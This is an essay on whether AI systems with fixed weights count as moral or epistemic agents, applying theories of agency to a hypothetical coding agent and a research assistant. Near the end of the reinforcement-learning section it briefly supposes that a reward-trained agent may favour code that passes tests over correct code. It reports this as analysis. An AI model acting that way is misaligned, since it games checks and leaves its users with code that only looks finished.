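# Moral and epistemic agency of AI systems that cannot revise their own learning

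## What a deployed AI system can and cannot learn

Moral and epistemic agency are the capacities that make it reasonable to hold someone accountable for their actions and beliefs, respectively. Both seem to involve learning from mistakes, since people expect an adult who gets something wrong to recognize it and do better next time. AI systems raise a difficulty because most of those in use stop changing once their developers finish training them. A user can point out a chatbot's error and get the right answer a moment later, but the exchange will normally not change the underlying model.

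### Training and use

Most of these systems are built on language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. A language model is a network of simple units, and each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that controls how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input. The developer does most of this training on a very large body of text, then adjusts the weights further, for instance by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer. The adjustment stops when the model goes into use. A system whose weights do not change during use is a fixed system.

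A fixed system's output depends on its weights, its context and chance. The context is all the text available to the model when it responds: instructions from the operator (whoever puts the system to use), the conversation so far, and any notes or documents added by the surrounding software. The model picks each word at random from the options its training left open, so two identical copies can answer the same question differently. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) therefore compare repeated runs rather than single replies in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*

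Context alone can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Schulz and Scheuber describe a 2025 experiment in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 the twenty items of a clinical anxiety questionnaire. With the items alone, GPT-4's answers scored in the range that indicates little or no anxiety in people. When a story about a car accident or a military ambush came first, the score rose into the high range, and adding a relaxation text after the story brought it part of the way down again. GPT-4's weights stayed the same throughout, so this was in-context learning, a change in behaviour caused by the context alone. Such a change disappears in a new conversation that lacks the text, whereas a change in the weights persists.

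A fixed system doesn't have to begin every conversation from nothing, though. The software around the model can save notes from one conversation and load them into the next, or search a store of documents and paste in the passages that seem relevant. In both cases the model simply gets more text to read. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) lists the advantages of keeping memory outside the model: people can inspect the notes, edit them and hand them to another system. But it also reports that most such memories are a flat collection or one growing file, so the model has to process more and more mixed material to answer each query.

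In *Learning on the Job*, The Memory Company (2026) measured how much an agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps) gains from keeping notes. One version of the agent could only search a fixed store of documents. Other versions turned each finished task into short written rules, based either on whether the task had succeeded or on later corrections, and could look those rules up in later tasks. All versions started with the same success rate. Over repeated trials, the rate stayed flat for the version with the fixed store and rose for the versions that accumulated rules, with both Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. The comparison therefore separates the effect of looking things up from the effect of accumulating rules from experience. The company sells this kind of memory, so independent replication would be welcome.

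Whether a deployed AI system learns by saving notes depends on what counts as learning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for keeping AI systems learning, counts changes that persist after deployment. An entry in a memory or a library of reusable skills would qualify. Extra computation on one question usually would not, because it may improve the answer but usually leaves the system as it was. Transformer uses the word more narrowly, for updates to a model's weights, which excludes note-keeping. Much of this disagreement is about whether the notes are part of the system. The model alone learns nothing from them, but the model together with its notes does learn something. This distinction matters later, because people who ask whether "the AI" can correct itself may mean either one.

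Changing a model's weights takes further training, which normally only the developer can do. But a firm that runs an open-weights model on its own machines can retrain its copy, and some research systems adjust part of their own weights during use. An ordinary user of an ordinary assistant cannot retrain it, and praising or correcting it in a chat does not change its weights.

Developers do retrain their models, but in successive versions rather than after every complaint. One reason is an unsolved technical problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. Hou and colleagues report experiments on models of one to seven billion weights in which knowledge of specialist fields, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as further tuning went on, and declined more in the larger models. In another test, training on a sequence of new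 tasks also weakened the models' safety behaviour, though some of the apparent loss was recoverable. People also want models to stay the same for commercial and practical reasons. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, defends static weights in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* by saying that "if it worked yesterday, it should work today". A model that kept learning could behave differently for different users, which would make it harder to secure and test.

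### Learning that happens somewhere else

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed, and that the learning that does happen is "outsourced" to human experts. Engineers collect and filter the data, decide what to reward, order the stages of training, measure performance, and start again if the results are poor. A child does much of this herself by choosing what to attend to, switching between watching and trying, and noticing when something is too hard for her. Dupoux and colleagues say AI models lack the corresponding abilities to select their own training data, switch flexibly between ways of learning, and sense their own performance.

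Dupoux and colleagues' claim that a deployed system learns "essentially nothing" is too strong if it covers the whole system, including its notes. They dismiss methods that adapt a system while it runs as minor variations on something rigid, but they are using a high standard of comparison, children who learn an entire language. Their claim that learning is outsourced to people holds up better. Even when a system writes rules for itself, people have usually decided what counts as success, when the system should write a rule and how it should retrieve it. If agency requires some control over one's own learning, the outsourcing claim is the one that matters.

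### Orders of learning

Learning can be first-order or higher-order. In first-order learning, a learner changes its beliefs or behaviour in response to experience, but its method and standards of learning stay the same. In higher-order learning, the learner assesses and changes what it has learned, or its method or standards of learning.

If a nurse discovers that a dose she memorised from a textbook is wrong and memorises the right one, that is first-order learning. She may also recheck everything else she learned from that chapter and discard what turns out to be wrong, which revises learned content. She may decide that a printed table is no longer good enough evidence for a dose, which revises a standard. Or she may start checking every dose against a current database before relying on it, which changes her method. People usually have these abilities together, so it is easy to overlook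 that a machine could have one without the others.

The practice of ranking kinds of learning owes much to the English anthropologist Gregory Bateson. In an essay written in 1964, Bateson (1972), in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, proposed that the useful question was not whether machines can learn but what level of learning a given machine achieves. He sorted the levels by the kind of error that each one corrects:

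- Zero learning: a response that, right or wrong, is not open to correction.
- Learning I: a change of choice within an unchanged set of alternatives.
- Learning II: a change in the process of Learning I, for example in the set of alternatives itself, or in how the learner divides experience into situations.
- Learning III: a change in the process of Learning II. Bateson thought it sometimes harmful to demand this of people.

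He added a Learning IV, which he doubted any adult organism achieves.

His best illustration of Learning II is a porpoise whose trainer rewarded her only for behaviour that she had not been rewarded for in earlier sessions. For fourteen sessions she mostly repeated whatever had last earned a fish, to no effect. Before the fifteenth she seemed very excited, and then she performed eight conspicuous pieces of behaviour, four of which nobody had seen in her species before. She had stopped learning which trick pays and had learned what kind of game it was. (It was not a clean experiment. The trainer handed out many unearned rewards along the way to keep the animal from giving up.)

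Behavior that involves only zero learning can be very clever. Bateson's example is the ideal "player" of mathematical game theory, who computes the best move from all the information available. The player can explore, bluff and respond to an opponent's strategy. But the player doesn't get better when a well-judged move turns out badly, because the reasoning contained no mistake to correct. The player will make the same calculation and the same move if the same problem comes up again.

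A fixed language model resembles the player only in that its errors add nothing to its future skill, unless something outside the weights records them. The player uses all its information correctly, but the model overlooks things in its context and misjudges evidence. Bateson thought an organism could learn from exactly these kinds of errors.

*The Logical Categories of Learning and Communication* (von Goldammer and Paul, 2007) places Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at zero learning. It places neural networks at Learning I, because training changes a network's data but not the instructions that govern the training. Learning II requires a machine that changes its own algorithms by its own effort. The paper also proposes a test taken from animal research, in which the experimenter teaches a learner that one signal means left and another means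 right, then repeatedly swaps the meanings to see whether the learner adjusts faster each time. According to the paper, nobody had ever observed this in a neural network. That claim was questionable even in 2007, because researchers had worked since the 1980s on meta-learning, which trains networks to learn new tasks faster. The requirement that the machine change its algorithms "by its own effort" holds up better, and it raises the same issue as the complaint about outsourcing.

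In-context learning is hard to place on Bateson's scale because the scale assumes that situations recur. To say that a dog has learned to salivate at a buzzer, one has to assume that Tuesday's buzzer is the same stimulus, in the same situation, as Monday's. Without that assumption, one could say that the dog was wired from the start to ignore a buzzer and to salivate at a buzzer that comes after many buzzers with food. All learning would then be zero learning. Bateson kept the assumption because animals do seem to divide their experience into situations that recur. For a fixed language model, though, the description without it is close to literally true, since a correction is part of the input and the weights already determine how likely each response is to an input that contains it. Within a single conversation, one can also accurately treat the user's question as the thing that recurs and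 the earlier conversation as experience, in which case the model has achieved something like Learning I.

Dupoux and colleagues use the term "higher order learning modes" in a different sense, to mean learning through communication, as when a child follows spoken instructions, and learning through imagination, as when an animal replays or simulates events in its head. Neither requires the learner to revise its standards or its method. The controller they propose for switching between modes of learning would stay fixed for the life of the system.

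### A correction on Monday and an error on Tuesday

In a hypothetical case, an engineering firm uses an AI assistant to draft specifications. The assistant cites an outdated edition of a fire-safety standard because its training text mentions the old edition far more often than the new one. An engineer tells the assistant that a new edition has replaced it, and every later draft in that conversation cites the new edition. The next day, a colleague asks for the same specification in a new conversation and gets a draft that cites the old edition.

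The assistant has not malfunctioned. Monday's correction is not in Tuesday's context, and the weights have not changed. Saying that the assistant forgot is slightly misleading, since it never stored the correction. A correct answer on Tuesday would not prove that the correction had lasted, because random sampling might have produced the new edition anyway. To find out, the firm would have to ask many times in fresh conversations and compare the results with those of an identical copy that had never received the correction.

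Suppose the assistant had saved a note on Monday with the instruction to cite the new edition. If the software loads the note on Tuesday and the model's output follows it, the draft cites the correct edition. This is lasting first-order learning by the assistant and its notes together, with the model's weights unchanged. The engineer can read the note and fix it if it is wrong. A colleague whose account has no access to the note still gets the old edition, and so does everyone if somebody deletes the note.

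A system might also save a more general note, such as "Before citing any standard, check which edition is in force." While the note is loaded, it works like a change of method, and the system would catch errors that nobody has yet reported. It is therefore hard to say flatly that the system cannot revise how it works. But its disposition to write such a note, and to prioritize it over everything else in the context, still comes from its fixed weights and from software that people designed.

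The developer could instead retrain the model on examples that cite the new edition. The assistant would then tend to cite it correctly in every conversation, for every customer, without a note. Someone at the developer would first have to hear about the error and confirm that the engineer was right, then check that the new training had not damaged something else. The assistant would have gained only one piece of content, and any higher-order learning would be the developer's. Whatever made the assistant favour the edition that its training text repeats most often would still be there when the next standard goes out of date, unless the developer looked for that as well.

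### Agents, knowers and the people who answer for them

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, with a profile of several dimensions that include goals, planning, learning from feedback and autonomy. On this view, a system that learns poorly is weaker on one dimension but can still be an agent. Other theories require an agent to have its own goals, maintain itself or respond to reasons.

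Epistemic agency is the capacity to form, assess and revise one's own beliefs, and to be answerable for them. It is close to what *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) calls reflective agency, the ability to accept or reject one's own beliefs and desires at a higher level, together with the further ability to assess them rationally. Checking one's own work is not enough for epistemic agency. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues that an AI agent that discards every conclusion it judges unjustified can get worse at telling sound reasoning from defective reasoning, because the part that judges may be unable to use information that the rest of the system relies on. Agolli treats a negative judgement as a reason to re-examine a conclusion, but not as sufficient grounds for discarding it.

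A moral agent can act for moral reasons, and so can properly be praised or blamed. People owe moral concern to infants but do not blame them, so a being can be owed moral concern without being a moral agent. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that artificial agents might be like infants and complex animals, which act with purposes but are not moral agents. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) examines the view that a moral agent is anything that can be held responsible, and concludes that AI systems are not moral agents even by that definition.

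To be responsible in the sense that matters for blame, someone must meet the conditions that make blame fair, which are usually some knowledge of what they were doing and some control over it. A responsibility gap arises when a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets those conditions. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify what happened, and someone may have that duty without being at fault. According to *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, most philosophers deny that AI agents can be held accountable, arguing that these agents have no real goals and so can't be expected to explain or justify what they do. That leaves the developer, the operator and the overseer (the person assigned to watch the system and correct it) to answer for what the system does.

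Fixed systems therefore raise three questions that actual cases can help settle. Is a system that cannot revise its own learning an agent, a knower or a moral agent, and according to which theories? Who is accountable for what it does, especially when it repeats an error that somebody has already corrected? What kind of oversight does each theory of agency require?

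## A language-model agent under rival theories of agency

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks a coding agent to move the shop's billing code from an old payment library to a new one. It is an ordinary agent that has a language model with fixed weights, tools for editing files and running commands, and a notes file that the surrounding software loads at the start of every session.

At nine in the morning the engineer types the task. The agent reads its notes, searches the code for every use of the old library, writes a plan of eight steps and starts on them. At eleven the billing tests fail with a message about duplicate records. The agent makes two repairs to the code, but neither helps. It then finds that each test run leaves records in the test database that make the next run fail. It resets the database and the tests pass. For the rest of the day it resets the database before every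 run. At five it submits the finished change for the engineer to review and adds a line to its notes, "Reset the test database before running the billing tests." The next morning a new session loads that line, and the agent resets the database before its first run.

Theories of agency disagree about whether the agent acted and whether it learned something, partly because it is unclear what the agent is. Most people would say that it did both.

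### The model or the model with its software

The model only produced text, some of it in the form of commands, and ordinary software ran those commands on the files. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a system as a learned core joined to an engineered runtime. The runtime assembles the text that the model processes, checks each command against a list of permitted ones, runs it and adds the result to the context. It also holds the rules for when to retry, when to stop and how to store notes, and these rules reach the model only if the runtime writes them into the context. The paper calls the boundary between model and runtime a Cartesian cut, after Descartes' division of mind from body, but it uses the term to describe how engineers build agents and makes no claim about minds.

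People also do some of their thinking outside their heads, with notebooks and calculators. But in a coding agent, the part outside the model includes memory and some of the selection of actions, which most people would regard as central to a mind. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* also reports that the same model can be reliable or surprisingly unstable depending on the prompt, memory format and retry rules. If the shop finds that its agent is good at migrations, that finding applies to the model and runtime together, and the agent might do worse with a different runtime.

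Another reason to doubt that the model alone is the agent is that the same weights may serve thousands of customers at once. If the model were the agent, a single agent would be repairing the shop's billing code while drafting someone else's wedding speech, with nothing connecting the two activities.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that the larger system is not a normal agent either. Before asking whether something plans or reasons, they say, one has to be able to pick it out and recognise it again. They set four conditions for this:

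- Identifiability: an observer can tell the agent from its environment and from other agents.
- Continuity: it remains the same agent from moment to moment within a session, while still being able to change.
- Persistence: it remains the same agent across sessions.
- Consistency: its descriptions, aims and actions do not contradict one another.

The coding agent has some trouble with all of them. If two instances share a model and have overlapping notes files, it is unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one. Slightly rewording the task can produce a different plan. Notes help, but Perrier and Bennett point out that the model's output may still contradict them.

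They add to their continuity condition that "An immutable system is not agentic," which excludes the model by itself. The model together with its notes did change between Monday and Tuesday, so it isn't excluded unless we assume that notes don't count as part of the system.

Perrier and Bennett also accept that corporations, which have no bodies, keep their identity through stable institutional practices such as law. A firm could do much the same for its coding agent by giving it one account, one notes file with a record of every edit, and one log of actions. Anyone could then say which agent submitted Monday's change. Identifying the agent doesn't establish that it behaves consistently enough to deserve trust, which Perrier and Bennett sensibly want people to measure before, during and after deployment. The best candidate for agency is therefore the whole coding agent, meaning the model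 with its runtime, tools and notes.

### Notes as data and notes as rules

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, wrote long before today's language models, but their definition suits software well because it doesn't require a mind. A system is an agent if it has three features:

- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
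- Adaptability: it can change the "transition rules" by which its state changes.

A system has these features only at some level of abstraction, which is a choice about what to observe in it. (They treat moral agency the same way, and think that it requires neither free will nor mental states.)

When a model is viewed only as turning a stretch of text into the next word, its weights stay the same, and only the text, which is outside the model, carries over from one calculation to the next. At this level the model has no lasting state to change, and it fails all three conditions.

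One can also observe the whole coding agent and count its notes, its conversation and the project files as its state. Now it is interactive, since each test result changes what is in the context. It is also autonomous, because it goes on changing files for hours without another word from the engineer. (This assumes that the tools belong to the agent. If they belong to its environment, every test result is a fresh stimulus.)

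Whether it is adaptable depends on how one treats the notes. Let *W* stand for the weights and the runtime's code, *n* for the notes, *x* for whatever comes in and *y* for what the agent does. Leaving chance aside, the agent's behaviour has the form

(*y*, *n*′) = F<sub>W</sub>(*x*, *n*)

where *n*′ is the updated notes file. In this description the notes are data. They change, but the rule F stays the same, so the agent isn't adaptable. One can also treat the notes as part of the rule and write

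*y* = G<sub>n</sub>(*x*)

where G<sub>n</sub> is the rule that describes the agent while its notes are *n*. On Monday morning, this rule leads from "test the billing code" to running the tests. On Tuesday it leads from the same instruction to resetting the database and then running the tests. The rule has changed as a result of what the agent did, so the agent is adaptable.

Both descriptions are accurate, even though the weights didn't change. If a fixed rule at some level were enough to rule out adaptability, nothing would be adaptable. The weights of a network in training change by a fixed procedure, so one could call them data and conclude that the network doesn't adapt. One could describe a brain the same way, as a state that changes according to fixed laws of physics.

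Whether to count the agent's notes as rules or as data depends on the question. An engineer who wants to predict what the agent will do should count them as rules. Someone who wants to know whether the agent can change how it writes and uses notes should count them as data, because the procedure for writing and using them is in *W*. The agent therefore changes its rules in the sense that matters for first-order learning but not in the sense that matters for higher-order learning, except perhaps when a note is about how to take notes.

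A coding agent with the right permissions could also edit its own runtime, since that is software too. The shop's agent doesn't have those permissions. If it did, it could rewrite its rules for retrying or for loading notes, which would change part of *W* but not the weights. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), which replies to Floridi and Sanders using their own levels of abstraction, asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it.

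### Agency by degrees

Other philosophers prefer to describe how much agency a system has and what kind. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, places every system on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. One system can then be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others.

The coding agent is clearly goal-directed in Dung's minimal sense, in which a system has a goal if attributing the goal helps to explain or predict its behaviour. The agent kept trying to make the tests pass after two repairs had failed, as we would expect if passing them were its goal. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it doesn't keep seeking out any particular state.

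Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. Dung says that language models without additions lack it because they only produce text for a person to act on. The coding agent's tools give it some efficacy, but the level is still low by his standard because the agent acts in a digital environment and an engineer checks its work.

Dung holds that planning requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, the value a step has because of what it makes possible later. Resetting a database does nothing for the billing code by itself, but it is worth doing because of the test run that follows. Dung excludes hard-wired sensitivity but doesn't say that the learning has to continue, so a model that acquired this sensitivity in training can qualify.

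Fixed weights matter most for autonomy. A minimally autonomous system can start itself. Dung points out that ChatGPT does nothing until someone sends it a prompt, and the coding agent likewise does nothing until nine o'clock. A timer would let either one start itself, which suggests that minimal autonomy isn't very important. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it learns about the world than on what its designer built in. Dung's example is a cat, which gains new preferences over its lifetime.

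A model's training is hard to place on either side of that line. Nobody wrote its knowledge of payment libraries in by hand, but the model had all of that knowledge before the agent encountered the shop's code. Dung's own test is whether a system can acquire behaviour and goals that its designer did not intentionally give it. Resetting this particular database before each run is new behaviour, but it is harder to find a new goal in the agent's work that day.

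Intentional agents act for reasons. Dung thinks a system does this if it has beliefs that it adjusts in light of new evidence, and if it can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. The coding agent dropped the hypothesis that the billing code was at fault and wrote down why. That looks like what Dung describes, but *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that the reasoning a model writes out may be plausible without matching the computation that produced its output. So we can't tell from the transcript whether the agent acts for reasons.

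Chai and Railton list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning and autonomy. They define learning as detecting that an outcome doesn't match an expectation and revising the expectation. The coding agent did this at eleven o'clock, when its repairs failed and it began to look outside the code. Chai and Railton explicitly count coding agents such as Claude Code as agents, and they find little reason to deny some agency even to a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room.

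They do say that static models are "no longer sufficient" for new tasks in new environments, and they recommend methods that adapt a system while it works. They criticize how well static models perform but don't deny that these models are agents.

Chai and Railton treat learning as a separate capacity. Dung has no dimension for it, but a system that can't learn scores lower on autonomy and probably on intentionality too. On both accounts, the shop's coding agent is an agent with an uneven profile, which seems a fair description. But neither account specifies how much agency is enough for a particular purpose. To decide whether its agent can be held to a commitment, the shop would still need an argument about which dimensions matter for commitments.

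### Goals that come from past learning

Some philosophers think that a system's history determines whether it has goals at all. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from the theory of the American philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that action is behaviour governed by thought and that only learning can make it so. For Dretske, an output of a certain type counts as an action when a system produces it through a route that meets these conditions:

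- The system has internal states that correlate with some feature of its environment.
- The system learns to produce that type of output when it is in those states.
- It learns this partly because the states correlate with that feature.

Red pellets put a bird's visual system into a certain state. The bird pecks at a few, finds them palatable, and learns to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. The state now causes the pecking because it indicates red pellets, and Dretske would say that the bird thinks there are red pellets in front of it and acts on that thought.

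Daniel Dennett questioned why learning has to set up this connection, since evolution or a designer could set up the same one. An obvious reply is that without this requirement, thermostats and plants would be agents. A thermostat has a state that correlates with cold and turns the heating on, and the scarlet gilia's flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying by itself because it only appeals to what people are inclined to say about the examples. He thinks one could add that an agent must have some independence from what its designer knew, but he doesn't develop the point and grants Dretske the learning requirement.

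The coding agent plausibly meets Dretske's conditions. Messages about duplicate records put the model into some internal state. Because such messages often come from leftover data, training made the model likely to respond to that state by looking for leftover data. If that is right, the agent was acting when it looked in the database. The conditions don't require the learning to continue, so a bird that lost the ability to learn would still be acting when it pecked at a red pellet.

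Butlin thinks these conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to sort pictures into a thousand categories. It has internal patterns that correlate with pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" because of that correlation. It therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but nobody would naturally call it an agent. Butlin thinks AlexNet falls short of agency because it was trained by supervised learning, in which the training procedure supplies the right answer for each input and the system's answer has no effect on which input it gets next.

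Reinforcement learning works differently. The system receives a score, called a reward, and no correct answer. Its output also affects its next input. To do well over a whole episode, it has to learn that a step with no immediate reward can lead to a situation where more reward is available. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of all the reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

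*R* + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards.

Suppose a system learns to run the billing tests in this way, with a reward of 1 when they pass and 0 for anything else. γ is 0.9, and all the estimates start at zero. The tests pass when the system runs them on a clean database, and after some repetition its estimate for that step reaches 1. The next time it resets a dirty database, it gets no reward, but it can now take a step whose estimate is 1. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the estimate for resetting rises. The system comes to reset the database because resetting leads to a step that earns a reward. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and adds it to Dretske's conditions as the mark of an agent.

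Whether the shop's coding agent passes then depends on how its developer trained the model. The first stage of training resembles AlexNet's. The model predicts the next word of an existing text, the procedure compares the prediction with the actual word, and the prediction has no effect on which text comes next. If the developer did nothing else, the model would seem to fail Butlin's condition, however well it imitated programmers who plan ahead. If the developer also rewarded the model for finishing long coding tasks, it would seem to pass. Two coding agents could therefore behave alike while only one of them was an agent in Butlin's sense. Anyone who thinks that goals depend on history has to accept some version of this odd result.

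Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the Cartesian cut. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that a model trained this way still depends on a runtime for its memory, permissions and stopping rules. The model gets its goals from its training history, but the runtime determines much of what it can do to pursue them.

In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer give some reason to doubt that learning can simply stop. They distinguish the abilities of agents from dispositions such as the fragility of a vase, which the vase has without doing anything. People acquire abilities through practice, by trying, getting feedback and adjusting, and they lose them without it, as can happen with a second language. Kasirzadeh and McGeer think that systems trained by reinforcement learning can have abilities of this general kind, though not quite like human ones.

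A fixed model doesn't fit this distinction neatly. It may have learned to program through something like practice, but it would keep that skill through ten years on a disk, much as a vase stays fragile in a cupboard. But Kasirzadeh and McGeer tie the need for upkeep to biological creatures, and they accept that an exact physical duplicate of a skilled person would have the skill at once. This suggests that skills fade without practice because of how brains work, and that a fixed model can still have abilities.

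New goals do stop forming in the weights when training ends. If training rewarded the model for passing tests, the agent may keep favouring code that passes tests even when the shop would prefer correct code, unless something in its context changes that.

### An agent that its own activity does not change

The enactive approach explains minds through the activity by which living things keep themselves going, and it is the least favourable to the coding agent. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, require three things of an autonomous agent:

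- Individuality: it produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- Normativity: some things are good or bad for it, because of what it needs to keep going.
- Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of its dealings with the environment, which it regulates according to those norms.

A bacterium meets all of these. Its metabolism makes its membrane and its other components. Sugar is good for it and some other chemicals are poisonous, and it swims towards the sugar. But Barandiaran and Almendros don't insist on metabolism. They think a person's habits also form a network that sustains itself, since acting on a habit strengthens it, and that many human norms come from the identity people build this way.

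They say a language model is not the product of its own activity and is "not even directly affected" by it. This is because of how it generates text. The context passes through a long series of fixed calculations, which produce one word. The software adds that word to the context and runs the same calculations on the longer text. Each word affects the next only by being part of the input. (Software often stores intermediate results to save time, but it could recompute all of them from the text.) The model's weights are the same after the task as before it. A programmer who spent a day on the same migration would be slightly changed by the work, even if she threw away her notes.

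This claim applies only to models that have finished training. During reinforcement learning, a model's outputs do lead to changes in its weights, although the developer's procedure makes those changes. The claim also covers only the model, not the whole coding agent, whose notes had gained a line by the evening. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that a model that can write plans and memories and read them back has more influence over its own course, and so partly meets the condition of interactional asymmetry.

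They still conclude that it isn't an autonomous agent. Other people keep the shop's agent running and pay for its electricity. It also has nothing at stake in the migration. If the tests had never passed, the shop would have suffered, but the agent would have been unaffected. The standards for its success or failure came from its training and the engineer.

Updating the weights during use wouldn't change Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict much. The model would then be directly affected by its own activity, but it still wouldn't sustain itself or have norms of its own.

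Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI systems easily meet all three conditions because they are distinguishable from their environment, use energy to change it, and have goals such as minimising error or maximising reward. He concludes that the conditions are too weak to distinguish AI systems from one another, and proposes a graded account instead. But he also says that an agent's norms must come from the system itself, and a goal that a developer programmed in doesn't obviously meet that requirement. His argument works only if we relax the condition that Barandiaran and Almendros care about most.

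Enactivists argue that an agent has to make or sustain itself because an action is more than an event. Someone who reaches for a bicycle acts, while someone whom the wind pushes towards it doesn't. This shows that an action has to come from the agent in some way, but not that the agent has to make or sustain itself. A historical theory such as Butlin's offers another way to distinguish purposeful behaviour from being pushed around. The enactive account has a better case on whether anything matters to the coding agent.

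### Whether in-context learning is enough

There was no new note between eleven and five on Monday. The agent kept resetting the database only because the record of the morning's trouble was still in its context. These theories would disagree about whether that counts as learning.

Chai and Railton's definition fits this case well, since the agent revised an expectation after a surprise. Dretske's conditions are harder to apply because they require a new connection between an internal state and a type of output, and no connection inside the model changed. One could say that the agent only exercised a disposition its weights already gave it, as in Bateson's zero learning.

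That description becomes less convincing when the link is arbitrary. Suppose that in this shop's code, and nowhere else, error 417 means that the database is dirty. The agent discovers this by trial and error and then resets the database whenever it gets that error. Training can explain why the model is good at picking up such links, but not why the agent responds to 417 in particular. The agent responds to it because the error correlates with a dirty database, as Dretske's third condition requires. If one counts the context as part of the system, the agent has learned to do something in his sense.

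This kind of learning is easily lost, though. A long day may produce more text than the model can take in at once, so the runtime has to shorten or drop some of it. If the record of the failure is lost, the agent also loses the habit it formed in response. The agent may well have no way to prevent this, because the rules for managing the context are in the runtime.

In-context learning is also limited in what it can provide. On Monday the agent learned a new means to an end it already had. Its training and the engineer's instruction had made passing tests count as success. An instruction in the context can redirect an agent, but the new goal then comes from whoever wrote the instruction. In-context learning therefore doesn't explain why a system has goals in the first place, as reinforcement learning does on Butlin's account. On that account, the coding agent's goals don't need to come from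 in-context learning, provided that they already came from its training.

In-context learning thus seldom determines whether the coding agent counts as an agent. It improves the coding agent's profile on the graded accounts, but the system was already an agent on those. It does not affect whether a model meets a historical condition, and it falls far short of what Barandiaran and Almendros require. It matters most for Floridi and Sanders, who require adaptability, but it meets that requirement only at a level of description that treats the context as part of the agent's rules.

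| Theory | What it requires of learning | Verdict on the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | The system can change its own transition rules, at a chosen level of description | An agent if its notes and context count as rules; not an agent if they count as data |
| Dung | Learned sensitivity to instrumental value for planning; continued learning for high autonomy | An agent in some respects, with low autonomy and efficacy; intentionality uncertain |
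| Chai and Railton | One capacity of seven: revising expectations after a mismatch | An agent, and a better one with its notes |
| Dretske | Past learning that connected internal states to outputs because of what the states indicate | Probably an agent, even if learning has stopped |
| Butlin | Past learning that was sensitive to the later effects of outputs, as in reinforcement learning | An agent if its training included this; probably not if it only predicted text |
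| Barandiaran and Almendros | No separate learning condition, but activity must sustain the system and give rise to its norms | Not an autonomous agent, though its tools and notes bring it somewhat closer |

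## A research assistant that repeats a false belief

A historian writing about nineteenth-century emigration uses an AI research assistant to find out which ships carried passengers. The assistant is a fixed system that can search the web but has no notes file. It repeatedly relies on a volunteer-run website that lists whether each of several thousand ships carried passengers. On Monday the historian checks 100 of the site's entries against port records and finds that only 60 are right. She pastes the results into the conversation, and the assistant agrees that the site is poor evidence and stops citing it. On Tuesday she asks about another ship in a new conversation, and the assistant cites the site as confidently as before.

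On yes-or-no questions, the site is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. A human colleague who revised a false belief on Monday and repeated it on Tuesday would seem careless or forgetful, but we would still think she forms beliefs and can answer for them. Whether the assistant is an epistemic agent depends on how well it revised the belief on Monday and how much it matters that it had lost the revision by Tuesday.

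### What the checks should change

Suppose the assistant starts at 50% on whether a ship carried passengers, and treats the site as 90% reliable whichever answer is true. The site says yes. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in response to evidence, gives

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

so a single entry takes the assistant from 50% to 90%. An assistant with that much trust in the site should expect about ten errors in 100 entries. The historian found forty.

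To learn from those errors, a learner has to treat the site's reliability as uncertain. One common way is to describe it with a Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), whose mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Here *a* and *b* are roughly counts of past successes and failures. Beta(9, 1) has a mean of 90%, as if the site had been right nine times and wrong once. Every correct entry adds one to *a*, and every error adds one to *b*. After the historian's 100 checks, the learner is at Beta(69, 41), with a mean of 69/110, or about 63%. The next time the site's answer is yes, the learner's probability rises from 50% to 63% instead of to 90%.

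One can score a forecaster by the average squared gap between the probability it gives and the truth, where lower is better. If the site is still right 60% of the time, someone who gives each entry a 90% chance of being true scores 0.33, and someone who gives it 63% scores 0.24. Ignoring the site and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. So the assistant, which trusts the site at 90%, would do better on Tuesday if it had never found the site.

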